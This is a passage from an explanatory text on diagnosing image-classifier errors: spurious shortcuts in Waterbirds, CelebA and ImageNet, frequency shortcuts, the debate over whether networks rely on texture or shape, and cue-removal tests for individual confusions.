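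The colour of the misplaced horses is better evidence that colour caused the errors than the colour of their neighbours. In this example, all the misplaced horses are white, compared with 5% of horses overall. If the outline had caused the errors, only about 5% of the misplaced horses would be white. Their neighbours would be mostly white whatever the cause, because 95% of the birds are white.

The second coordinate still encodes the outline, even though it barely affects the distances. A new head that used only this coordinate would label 75% of the white horses correctly, which matters when choosing a repair.

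### Adding a shortcut in steps

In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) added a shortcut to a training set in steps and compared the resulting spaces. They used images from dSprites, a set of small drawings of white squares, ovals and hearts on black. In a share b of the training images, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The other images had random positions, which match this pattern a third of the time, so the shortcut held in b + (1 − b)/3 of the training images. In the test images, position had no connection with shape.

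They then took the vectors of 1,000 test images from the last layer before the head and computed the cosine similarity of every pair:

| b | Shortcut holds in | Accuracy on test images | Which images have similar vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | high | same shape |
| 0.4 | 60% | higher than with b = 0 | same shape, with traces of position |
| 0.5 | 67% | highest | same shape, with some effect of position |
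| 0.7 | 80% | lower | same shape less clearly, same position more clearly |
| 0.9 | 93% | close to guessing | same position |

Only the mix of training images changed, so this is good evidence that a shortcut can reorganise the space. The descriptions of similarity are based on visible patterns in the data rather than a single measurement, but the change from similarity by shape to similarity by position is large.

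The two-cue example does not fully explain this result. In that example, relying on colour made sense because the outline was often wrong. In dSprites the shape is always right, and the network learned it easily when b was 0. When b was 0.9, the network still relied on position, probably because position is easier to learn.

With a small bias (b between 0.1 and 0.5), accuracy on the test images was higher than with no bias. O'Mahony and colleagues guess that the extra signal helped training find a better solution. Finding an attribute in the representation space is therefore not enough to show that it causes errors.

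The images with the highest scores gave little sign of the shortcut. With b at 0.4, the six highest-scoring squares were all large but did not share a position. Six images with scores near zero were more informative. Three were other shapes on the left, where squares usually appeared, and two were squares elsewhere.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most research on shortcuts uses two photographic datasets that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced as tests. For Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests or of lakes and oceans. In training, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. For CelebA, the network has to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the other attribute is gender. Waterbirds is still in use, for example in *Automated Background Swapping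 for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). These are the training groups, with the Waterbirds counts from *ExMap* (2024):

| Dataset | Class | Attribute | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | land bird | land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | land bird | water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | water bird | land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds | water bird | water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
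| CelebA | not blond | woman | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | not blond | man | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | blond | woman | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | blond | man | 1,387 | 0.9% |

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network on each dataset in the ordinary way. Average accuracy on test images was 97.3% for Waterbirds and 94.8% for CelebA. Accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst, called worst-group accuracy, was only 60.0% for Waterbirds and 41.1% for CelebA. The averages are so high partly because they weight each group by its share of the training set. On the training images, even the worst group had an accuracy of at least 99.9%.

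Neither dataset isolates the effect of a shortcut, because the classes also differ in size. Waterbirds has 3,682 land birds and 1,113 water birds, so water birds on land belong to a rare class as well as a rare group. Konforti and colleagues' concept model did much worse on water birds on land than on land birds on water. The background is misleading in both groups, so the gap probably comes at least partly from the difference in numbers.

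The shortcut is much stronger in Waterbirds than in CelebA. Changing the background from land to water multiplies the odds of a water bird in the training set by

(1,057 / 184) / (56 / 3,498) ≈ 359

By the same calculation, the odds of blond hair in CelebA are about 15 times as high for women as for men. A man's hair therefore has to look much more clearly blond than a woman's to get the same score. Gender alone never makes "blond" the best guess, because most of the women are not blond either.

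Yet the worst group did worse in CelebA. One likely reason is that hair colour is often ambiguous. O'Mahony and colleagues selected 3,839 CelebA images whose scores were close to zero and used another model to classify each person as blond or not. Its classification differed from the label for 1,679 of them. Some apparent errors among blond men may therefore come from wrong or debatable labels.

The 3,839 selected images, which contained 55% of the network's errors, were still useful for finding the shortcut. On a UMAP plot of all the CelebA images, the larger groups mostly hid the blond men, and clustering the full set revealed no shortcut. When O'Mahony and colleagues removed the selected images with disputed labels and clustered the rest, one of three clusters consisted largely of blond people with short or tied-back hair or large chins. Some of them were women, so the shortcut may involve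 these features more than gender.

### Why the rare groups stay misplaced

A network can reach 100% training accuracy on water birds on land by memorising the 56 training images, without learning to recognise new ones. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this with artificial data in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. Each of the 3,000 training examples had 100 numbers that depended on its class and 100 that depended on another attribute, which matched the class in 90% of the examples. The class numbers were much noisier, with a variance of 100 compared with 1 for the attribute numbers.

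When models of different sizes were trained with the same total weight on each group, the best small model had an error rate of 28.5% on the worst group. Large models fitted every training example, but their error rate on the worst group was about 55%. When the four groups had equal numbers of examples, large models did better than small ones.

One explanation is that a large model can fit all the training labels in several ways, and training favours the one that requires memorising the fewest examples. By a rough count, a model that relies on the attribute has to memorise the 300 examples where the attribute points to the wrong class. A model that relies on the average of the 100 class numbers has to memorise about 480, because that average points to the correct class about 84% of the time. Training therefore favours the attribute. If the groups were equal in size, relying on the attribute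 would mean memorising 1,500 examples, so training would favour the class numbers instead.

Results on real images were similar. On Waterbirds, the error rate on the worst group was 26.6% for a small model and at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit every training image. On CelebA, it rose from 25.6% for the narrowest network to over 60% for wide ones. These models were also trained with equal weight on each group. With ordinary training, the worst group's error was high at every model size, so using a smaller model does not solve the problem by itself.

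The order in which a network learns may make the problem worse. In *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a version of CIFAR-10 in which 95% of the images in each class have the same kind of visual corruption. During the first 60 of 500 passes through the data, accuracy on these images rose quickly and the vectors moved towards the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse. The network then learned the labels of the other 5%, but accuracy on new images like these stayed low and their vectors did not converge.

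Wang and colleagues argue that the early arrangement is hard to undo, especially when so few images contradict it. The experiment does not separate the effect of the early arrangement from the effect of having few examples, which also hurts performance when there is no shortcut. Still, their argument fits a result that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues report for Waterbirds, where accuracy on the worst group was 6.7% after one pass through the data and 60.0% after full training.

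### Shortcuts in ordinary datasets

Researchers planted the shortcut in Waterbirds, but similar ones arise by accident. PASCAL VOC is a collection of everyday photographs in 20 classes. About a fifth of its horse pictures contain a tag naming their source, and networks used the tag to recognise horses, as Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) recount in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*

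*ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same collection to demonstrate a tool for finding shortcuts by eye. The user selects image patches that show a concept, such as grass. The tool averages their vectors and finds which class's training images are more similar to that average. Bottles that the network mistook for cars were mostly red, while those it mistook for chairs were mostly yellow or stood in furnished rooms. The training images most similar to the concept "yellow" were mostly of wooden chairs or chairs on wooden floors. The network also mistook birds in cages or behind fences for aeroplanes. The concept of straight lines was closer to the training images of aeroplanes, which often stood on runways, than to those of birds.

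The bottles are only suggestive evidence of a colour shortcut, since the classifier could label a yellow bottle in a furnished room a chair because of its colour or the furniture. Ahn and colleagues also found that the same concept can favour different classes in different comparisons. Red and blue stripes were closer to aeroplanes than to birds, but closer to trains than to aeroplanes, so it makes sense to look for a shortcut between two particular classes.

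Someone who looks at an image's neighbours can also infer the wrong shortcut. In another test, Ahn and colleagues trained a network on cats and dogs after removing training images so that people appeared mainly with dogs. On the plot, misclassified images of cats with people lay among images of dogs with light fur. One expert guessed that the network mistook skin for fur. The link between people and dogs in the training set would explain the error just as well.

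People also seem to overlook colour. In a user study, Ahn and colleagues strengthened five shortcuts in the cats and dogs data. Of the eleven people who used the tool, eight found that cages favoured "cat" and seven found that grass favoured "dog". Only one noticed red or pink objects, and nobody noticed blue. These colours had the weakest links to a class, which may be why people missed them.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for misleading features. For each class, they split the score into one contribution per coordinate of the image's vector, as in the ResNet-32 experiment. They then used PCA to find the main ways these contributions varied among the class's training images. Each resulting component added its own part to the score. People inspected ten components per class, each shown with five training images and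 an artificial image that strongly activated it, and agreed on 322 misleading features in 230 classes. Bird feeders raised the score for "hummingbird", graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves for "koala".

To check that these features could cause errors on their own, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that showed the feature but not the class. Four networks labelled feeders without hummingbirds as hummingbirds. Some of these pictures showed bees on a feeder, and "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Neuhaus and colleagues selected pictures on which the networks agreed, so these examples show that the error happens but not how often.

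A full feeder is visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training images, but it can still become a shortcut because feeders are rare in other images. If one in 10,000 other images shows a feeder, seeing one multiplies the odds of "hummingbird" by 0.15 / 0.0001 = 1,500, while not seeing one multiplies them by about 0.85. The shortcut therefore pulls other images with feeders into the hummingbird cluster but hardly pushes hummingbirds without feeders out of it. Checking only misclassified hummingbirds would not reveal the shortcut, nor would a test set with no feeders in other classes.

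Neuhaus and colleagues also collected 75 pictures for each of 100 features, showing the feature without the class. They scored each network by how often it gives the class a higher probability for a real test image of the class than for one of these pictures. A network that does not rely on the feature should score 1. Networks trained only on the usual 1,000 classes scored between 0.63 and 0.88, while several first trained on about 21,000 classes reached 0.89 to 0.92. Some of the misleading objects, such as bird feeders, are classes in the larger dataset, which probably helped.

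### Shortcuts in frequencies

Some shortcuts are hard to see because they are patterns spread over the whole image. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies capture gradual changes in brightness and colour, and high frequencies capture fine detail. A frequency shortcut is a small set of these waves that is enough for a network to recognise a class.

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, looked for such sets in networks trained on ten ImageNet classes. They removed one frequency at a time from the images of a class and measured how much the loss rose. They then kept only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for that class, applied this filter to the test images of every class, and ran the network again:

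| Training images | Filter for | Images of the class still recognised | Other images given that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | zebra | 80% | 12% |
| Ordinary | container ship | 54% | 19% |
| With altered textures | Siamese cat | 98% | 55% |

A high figure in both columns suggests a shortcut, because the same few frequencies are enough for the network to recognise the class and to mislabel other images as that class. Some of the wrong labels may simply occur because the filtered images look unlike anything in training and the network still has to choose one of ten classes.

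The shortcut for container ships was a texture. The shortcut for Siamese cats was a shape, and it appeared in a network trained on images whose textures had been altered to make it rely more on shape. Other shortcuts were colours. Removing one type of cue can therefore lead a network to a shortcut based on another. These examples don't settle whether networks prefer texture in general.

Wang and colleagues also tested the zebra shortcut without filtering. The network labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with a probability of 99.8%. It labelled a horse as an ox because "horse" was not one of its ten classes. When they blended the two pictures, with 60% of the horse and 40% of the clothes, the probability of "zebra" was still 97.3%. This is consistent with the network relying on stripes, although they tested only one pair of pictures.

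Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio later developed a faster search for frequency shortcuts, which cut the estimated time for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 354 days to about nine. They found these shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers, the two main designs for image classifiers. Most of the shortcuts were textures, which helped accuracy on new test sets that preserved texture but hurt it on drawings, cartoons and other artistic versions. Good accuracy on new photographs is therefore weak evidence that a network has avoided shortcuts.

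### When texture is the real signal

In some fields, a classifier should use texture. Tissue types under a microscope differ in their fine structure, as do fabrics and ground surfaces. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* that networks in these fields often rely instead on gradual changes in brightness, such as shading or camera effects.

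One study removed the lowest frequencies from both training and test images and trained new networks from scratch. Accuracy rose by up to 10% on tasks that depend on texture, but by only 0.6% on CIFAR-10, where shape matters more. On tissue images, a ResNet-50 improved from 84% to 88%. A model pretrained on tissue images, with more than ten times as many parameters, reached 90%.

Relying on shading lowered accuracy even on new images from the same source, whereas the shortcut in the example with horses and birds raised accuracy on images with the same mix as the training set. Unequal groups therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Şirin and colleagues point to theoretical work showing that training strengthens simple features faster than complex ones, even when the complex ones predict the label better. Removing shading may also make training easier in other ways, so avoiding the shortcut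 may not account for all of the gain in accuracy.

Artificial fog, which mainly alters the low frequencies, cut accuracy by as much as 70% on these tasks. Removing those frequencies raised accuracy on foggy images by up to 40%. Smaller images made the problem worse. For ground surfaces, the lowest frequency accounted for 28% of accuracy at 224 × 224 pixels and 47% at 56 × 56.

Among pretrained networks, DINOv2 (the predecessor of DINOv3) became slightly more accurate when Şirin and colleagues removed the lowest frequencies, while CLIP became much less accurate. They conclude that CLIP is heavily biased towards low frequencies. But they retrained only a linear layer on top of each network, so CLIP could not learn new features to replace the missing ones. Its drop in accuracy shows that it uses low frequencies, but not whether this causes it to misclassify images.

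## Do classifiers go by texture, colour or shape?

Networks can learn shortcuts based on texture, like the zebra's stripes, or on shape, like the one for Siamese cats. Researchers have disagreed for years about which cue image classifiers normally use. The answer matters for diagnosis. If networks generally went by texture, we could guess without testing that a leopard was among jaguars because of its spotted fur, and we would often be right.

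### The cue-conflict experiment

The best-known evidence comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They tested convolutional networks on pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. They made these pictures with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of a second. When a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was given a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, it labelled it an Indian elephant with a probability of 63.9%. Its next two most probable labels were not cats either.

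The full set had 1,280 pictures, made from 160 objects and 48 textures in 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle and truck. All four networks in the experiment had classified every source picture correctly. Ten people also saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The score is

shape share = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

where n_shape is the number of pictures that received the label of their shape and n_texture the number that received the label of their texture. Pictures with any other label do not count.

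People had a shape share of 95.9%. The networks ranged from 42.9% for AlexNet, the oldest, to 17.2% for VGG16, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture.

They also tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can only use small patches of the image. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, the correct class was among the network's top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. A patch that small can't contain the outline of an object, so a network can classify most ImageNet pictures correctly by this measure without using outlines, though an unrestricted network may still use them.

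The bias towards texture does not come from the network's design. When a ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, the share of its decisions that followed shape rather than texture rose to 81%.

### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the blended pictures favoured texture over shape. The repainting carried over colour and pieces of outline along with the texture. Some of the textures were rows of whole objects, such as bottles side by side. The texture also covered the background, so it filled more of the picture than the shape did. People may have been nudged towards shape instead, because the icons they clicked on were silhouettes.

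They also point out that a network may follow the more conspicuous cue when two cues disagree, yet depend on the other one in ordinary photographs. They therefore removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories, and measured

retained accuracy = accuracy without the cue / accuracy on the original photographs

To remove global shape, the arrangement of the whole object, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, the form of the parts. For texture, they used a filter that smooths fine variation but keeps strong edges, and for colour they converted the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. These are some of the retained accuracies:

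| Viewer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT, a transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about as much accuracy without texture as without global shape, and far more without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape. The photographs were 224 pixels wide, so the pieces were about 75 pixels wide in the coarse grid and 37 in the fine one. "Local shape" here means structure that stays intact in the larger pieces but not in the smaller ones, perhaps a dog's head or a car's wheel.

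The comparison with texture is less clear than it looks in the table, because the filter was much weaker than the shuffling. By the paper's measures, the filter left 52% of the texture, while shuffling the 6 × 6 grid left 18% of the shape. These two figures are not directly comparable either, because the shape measure compares edges at the same position before and after, so it would fall even if someone only shifted the whole picture sideways.

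Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. To test their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew these edges onto the unshuffled picture. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone cut the basic ResNet-50's score to 54%, while shuffling cut it to 7%. For ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, the scores were 91% and 35%. The loss of shape clearly matters, but a good part of ResNet-50's drop came from the lines.

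The newer training recipe blanks out rectangles in the training images and pastes pieces of one image into another, so the network has already seen edges like these. The improvement from 28% to 62% may mean that the network has become less dependent on local shape, or simply that it is more used to cut-up pictures. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between training and test images could affect the results.

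A ResNet-50 had classified most of the 800 photographs with high confidence, so they probably showed several clear cues at once. A misclassified image may have fewer clear cues, so removing one could change the predicted label much more easily.

### Which classes and subjects depend on which cue

Texture mattered more when the network had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes than among 16 broad categories. Without texture, average retained accuracy was 62% for the 1,000 classes and 80% for the 16 categories. This is plausible because mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as an error only with the 1,000 classes. For those classes, average retained accuracy without local shape was 24%, and 88% of them lost more accuracy from removing local shape than from smoothing.

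The exceptions are useful when diagnosing particular classes. Classification of zebras, corn, spider's webs and stone walls depended unusually little on local shape. It depended unusually strongly on texture for Chesapeake Bay retrievers, stingrays and bath towels, and on colour for sunglasses, coffeepots and ladles. If a classifier confuses ladles with spoons, it would be worth checking colour as well as the more obvious explanation, their similar shape.

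Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 networks on other kinds of images. On everyday photographs, shuffling hurt performance the most. On medical images, removing colour usually caused a large drop, except on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing hurt performance moderately on slides of tissue and blood cells but little on pictures of retinas and skin. On satellite and aerial images, smoothing hurt performance substantially in all five datasets, probably because classes such as farmland and housing consist of repeating patterns. Removing colour also hurt performance on these images.

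Part of this difference arises because the networks for everyday photographs were pretrained on ImageNet, while those for medical and aerial images were not. When the aerial networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, their performance dropped up to 20% less after texture or colour was removed. Networks for everyday photographs were more sensitive to both when trained from scratch. But the general pattern remained, so results from ImageNet are a poor guide to why a classifier confuses two kinds of tissue.

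### Showing one cue on its own

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agree that the cues in the blended pictures leak into each other, and add that one cue is often stronger than the other. In one picture, elephant skin almost completely hides the shape of a keyboard. People asked to name both cues got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time.

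The original score also uses only the 16 categories. If a network ranks rabbit first and cat second, but rabbit is not one of the 16, the network is scored as having recognised a cat. When Kim and colleagues allowed answers from all the ImageNet classes, the convolutional networks' answers matched the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. In about three quarters of the pictures the answer matched neither, and the shape share excludes all of these.

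A ratio also doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape share of 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8, and so does one that names them in 80% and 20%. The share can even rise when a network gets worse at recognising shapes, if its recognition of textures falls by a larger proportion.

Their alternative, REFINED-BIAS, shows one cue at a time. It has 6,000 pictures from 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and appear as white contours on black. The other ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs, and appear as rearranged patches from inside the object. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. The score for each cue is

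sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/r_i

where r_i is the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all classes for picture i, and N is the number of pictures. If the correct class comes first, second and fourth in three pictures, the sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58. These are some of the results, next to the shape share from the blended pictures:

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape share, blended pictures |
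|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet with 9 × 9 patches | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| CMT-B, part transformer | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The basic ResNet-50 is about equally sensitive to shape and texture. Newer training made it much better at recognising shapes but hardly changed its shape share. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny deliberate changes to the pixels, more than tripled the shape share but made the network worse at recognising both pure shapes and pure textures.

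A network that is equally sensitive to shape and texture may still give them unequal weight in the same photograph. The shape score comes from hourglasses and the texture score from strawberries, so their ratio depends on how easy the chosen classes are. When Kim and colleagues tried less distinctive classes, the expected effects of shape-focused training were no longer statistically significant. White contours on black also look very different from photographs, which is the problem that led Geirhos and colleagues to blend pictures. However, convolutional networks still recognised 46% of these shapes on average.

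Kim and colleagues judge a benchmark partly by whether it gives the results they expect. They expect shape-focused training to raise the preference for shape and adversarial training to leave it unchanged. The first expectation is reasonable, but the second is less certain. If adversarial training does make networks follow shape when cues conflict, the result from the blended pictures was correct.

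They make two criticisms of Burgert and colleagues. First, the suppression test does not fully deal with fine texture, which fits the 52% that the filter left behind. Second, the test still relies on a ratio. This is less serious, because retained accuracy compares a network's accuracy with its own accuracy on the original photographs, where every network in the test scored between 86% and 95%.

Kim and colleagues also ran the suppression test on networks with shape-focused training and found an apparent shift towards texture. This may be because the test removes texture by smoothing, so it would count sensitivity to blur as reliance on texture. Geirhos and colleagues had found that blurring harmed their network trained on repainted pictures more than it harmed an ordinary one, possibly because paintings have many sharp edges.

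### What is left of the texture claim

When an older ImageNet network labels an image that blends one class's shape with another's texture, and the label matches one of the two, it usually matches the texture, as originally observed. The broader claim that such networks classify mainly by texture does not hold up well. It is true of networks that only use small patches, but the basic ResNet-50 classifies pure shapes about as well as pure textures, and it does badly when the local shapes in an image are broken up.

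The groups also measured different things. Blending shows which cue the network follows when two conflict. Removing a cue shows whether the network can still classify images without it, and a pure outline or texture shows whether that cue is enough. A network could recognise a cat equally well by its outline or its fur, follow the fur when the outline is a dog's, and lose almost no accuracy when either cue is missing. People retained 97% of their accuracy without global shape, but they may still use it when it is available.

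Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a wall of bottles counts as texture. Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. Both groups found that older networks handle the loss or distortion of local detail worse than people do. Colour gets less attention, which seems reasonable for everyday photographs. The basic ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy without colour, while networks given only colour were nearly useless.

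For diagnosis, then, texture is not a safe default explanation. The right one depends on the network, the subject and the pair of classes.

### Outlines and parts

A network can be very sensitive to shape and still make shape confusions, because some classes look alike. Two classes can share an outline but differ in their parts, like the iPod and the comic book in Kim and colleagues' example, which are both rectangles. Other classes, such as cars and trucks, share wheels and windows but differ in proportions and in how the parts fit together.

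The classifier has to recognise the parts to separate an iPod from a comic book, so it may fail if the picture is small or the screen is in shadow. It has to combine information from across the picture to separate a car from a truck, and convolutional networks differ in how well they can do this. The receptive field is the area of the picture that can affect one unit of the network. Kim and colleagues compared convolutional networks trained in the same way and found that shape sensitivity rose with receptive field size (a rank correlation of 0.94) and texture sensitivity fell (−0.91). These networks also differ in other ways, such as depth, so the receptive field may not be the only cause.

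Networks with small receptive fields should therefore confuse classes that share parts more often than classes that share only an outline. Cutting an image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles is a rough way to tell the two kinds of confusion apart. Shuffling disrupts the outline but leaves many parts whole, so confusions based on shared parts should often remain, while those based on a shared outline should weaken.

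### Can the head's weights predict confusions?

If two classes look alike to a network, its classifier head may already show it. The difference between the scores of classes a and b is

s_a − s_b = (w_a − w_b) · z + b_a − b_b

When the two weight vectors are nearly the same, this difference depends only weakly on the image, and a small change in z can switch the predicted label from one class to the other. Comparing weight vectors could therefore predict likely confusions without running any test images.

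Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, tested this on eight networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of weight vectors and built a graph of the classes, with stronger links between more similar classes. They built a second graph from the confusion matrix, with stronger links between classes that the network confused more often. They then kept only the strongest links in each graph and counted how many appeared in both.

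The agreement was higher in networks with greater "semantic depth", which measures how specific a category two linked classes share in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. Two dogs share a very specific category, but a golden retriever and a garbage truck share little more than being physical objects. The weights are therefore a better guide to errors in networks that link closely related classes. The evidence for this trend is limited, because Filus and colleagues studied only eight networks, and the average depths were all between about 7.1 and 7.6 when they did not cluster the classes first.

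The method also discards information. 100 classes form 4,950 possible pairs, but the reduced graph keeps at most 99 links and allows no loops. If a network confuses three classes with one another, the reduced graph drops at least one of the three links. The confusion graph also averages the two directions, so it can't show that the network mislabels flatfish as men more often than men as flatfish.

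A more basic limit applies to networks that train for a long time. Under neural collapse, the weight vectors are all equally far apart, so their distances would not show which classes look alike, even if the network still confused cats with dogs on new images. Filus and colleagues observed that semantic depth rose quickly early in training and then declined, which would fit a gradual move towards neural collapse. Weights saved partway through training might therefore predict confusions better than the final ones.

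Correctly predicting that a network will confuse two classes does not explain why, because their weights can be close whether the classes share a background, a shape or a colour. In one network, "coral reef" was close to "rock beauty", a fish that lives on reefs, presumably because the two appear in the same photographs. It was also close to "bolete", a mushroom that grows in clumps a little like coral. Another network linked toucans with green mambas, perhaps because of their green markings or the foliage around them.

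### Likeness or distraction?

Bennett and Min (2020), in *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications*, tried to separate confusions between inherently similar classes from those caused by distracting features, such as the background. They trained six convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and examined which wrong labels each class received. In all six, many misclassified cats were labelled as dogs and many misclassified dogs as cats. Cars and trucks were also confused in both directions. Misclassified ships were often labelled as planes, but the reverse was less common in three of the networks.

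They proposed that two-way confusions come from inherent likeness and one-way confusions from distracting features. If so, confusions caused by likeness should be the same in every network, while those caused by distracting features should vary. One exception in their results is that all six networks misclassified frogs as cats more often than cats as frogs. "Cat" also had the highest or second-highest error rate in every network, and a class with such a loose cluster may be prone to many kinds of error.

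Bennett and Min then compared the scores of the correct and incorrect classes, expecting the two types of error to differ, but found no significant difference. At least by this measure, the size of a classifier's mistake did not indicate its cause.

They learned something from changing the images that the scores had not shown. For two ships that VGG16 had labelled planes, they used a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the answer. The marked pixels were mostly in the background. They blacked out boxes around the top 5% of these pixels, except any on the ship, and the network then labelled both pictures correctly. With only two pictures and no comparison with boxes placed at random, this is more an illustration than a test.

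### Testing one confusion

The same approach can help to identify the cue behind a particular confusion. It requires some misclassified images and some correctly classified images of both classes. For each image:

1. Make a greyscale copy, a smoothed copy and one with both changes.
2. Make copies with shuffled 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 grids, and unshuffled copies with the same edges drawn on them.
3. Compute the lead of the wrong class over the right one, s_wrong − s_right, for every copy.

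Suppose a classifier labels some maples as oaks and some ladles as spoons. The average leads might look like this:

| Copy | Maples labelled oak | Ladles labelled spoon |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Greyscale | −0.3 | 1.4 |
| Smoothed | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Greyscale and smoothed | −0.4 | 1.5 |
| Edges of a 3 × 3 grid | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Shuffled 3 × 3 grid | 1.7 | 0.1 |

The maple errors seem to come from colour, because only converting the images to greyscale removes the oak's lead. The network still classifies the ladles as spoons without colour and with less texture, but not when the outline is broken up, which suggests that a shared outline causes the confusion. Shared parts would be a more likely cause if the spoon's lead had survived the 3 × 3 grid but vanished with the 6 × 6 one. If texture is the cause of an error, smoothing should reduce the lead, and a greyscale copy with shuffled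 pieces should keep much of it.

A class's lead that survives a change to the image is better evidence than one that disappears under shuffling, because shuffling tends to weaken the evidence for every class. Correctly classified images are needed for a similar reason. If the network labels every grey tree a maple, converting the images to greyscale will correct the misclassified maples but make the network mislabel the oaks, and we would learn little about why it misclassified the maples in the first place.

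Each change removes only part of the cue it targets. Greyscale removes hue but keeps brightness, so a white horse still looks paler than a brown one. Recolouring the animal would be a better test. The smoothing filter leaves about half the texture, so an unchanged lead does not rule out a texture error. An ordinary blur is a useful second check. Burgert and colleagues found that it left only 35% of the texture, but it also left less of the shape, 66% instead of 80%.

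The changes can also show whether a cue moved the image in the representation space. Greyscale may shift all the images, so the class means should be computed from greyscale copies too. A positive m(z) indicates a placement error. If the maples' m(z) becomes negative in greyscale, colour probably helped to place them among the oaks. If the predicted labels become correct but m(z) stays positive, the maples are still misplaced, even though the head now separates them from the oaks.

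## How can a suspected cause be confirmed, and what else could explain the error?

Removing one cue at a time can show that a network confuses ladles with spoons because of their outline, but only if the object in the picture really is a ladle. Several explanations for an error have nothing to do with class imbalance, shortcuts or shared shapes, and each can put an image outside the cluster of its labelled class:

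- The label is wrong, and the network has placed the image correctly.
- The picture shows several objects. If a photograph labelled "ox" also contains a barn, the answer "barn" counts as an error.
- Two classes overlap. ImageNet has the class "tusker", meaning any animal with tusks, as well as "African elephant".
- The main object belongs to none of the classes, so the network picks the most similar one, such as "hamster" for a chinchilla.
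- The object is an unusual specimen of its class.

### How often the classifier is really at fault

In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues examined every mistake that ViT-3B, a transformer with three billion parameters, made on 20,000 of ImageNet's validation images (photographs set aside for testing). An answer counted as a mistake only if it matched none of the objects that earlier reviewers had accepted for the picture. This left 676 mistakes, which a panel of five reviewers sorted:

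| Panel's verdict | Mistakes | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right or debatable, or label faulty | 298 | 44% | A "bee" that the network labelled a fly was a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly |
| Confusion of similar classes (fine-grained error) | 242 | 36% | A wall clock labelled a sundial |
| Object outside the list of classes | 54 | 8% | A chinchilla labelled a hamster |
| Misleading surroundings (spurious correlation) | 52 | 8% | "Desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and a mouse but no computer |
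| Unusual specimen | 30 | 4% | A stove labelled a hamper |

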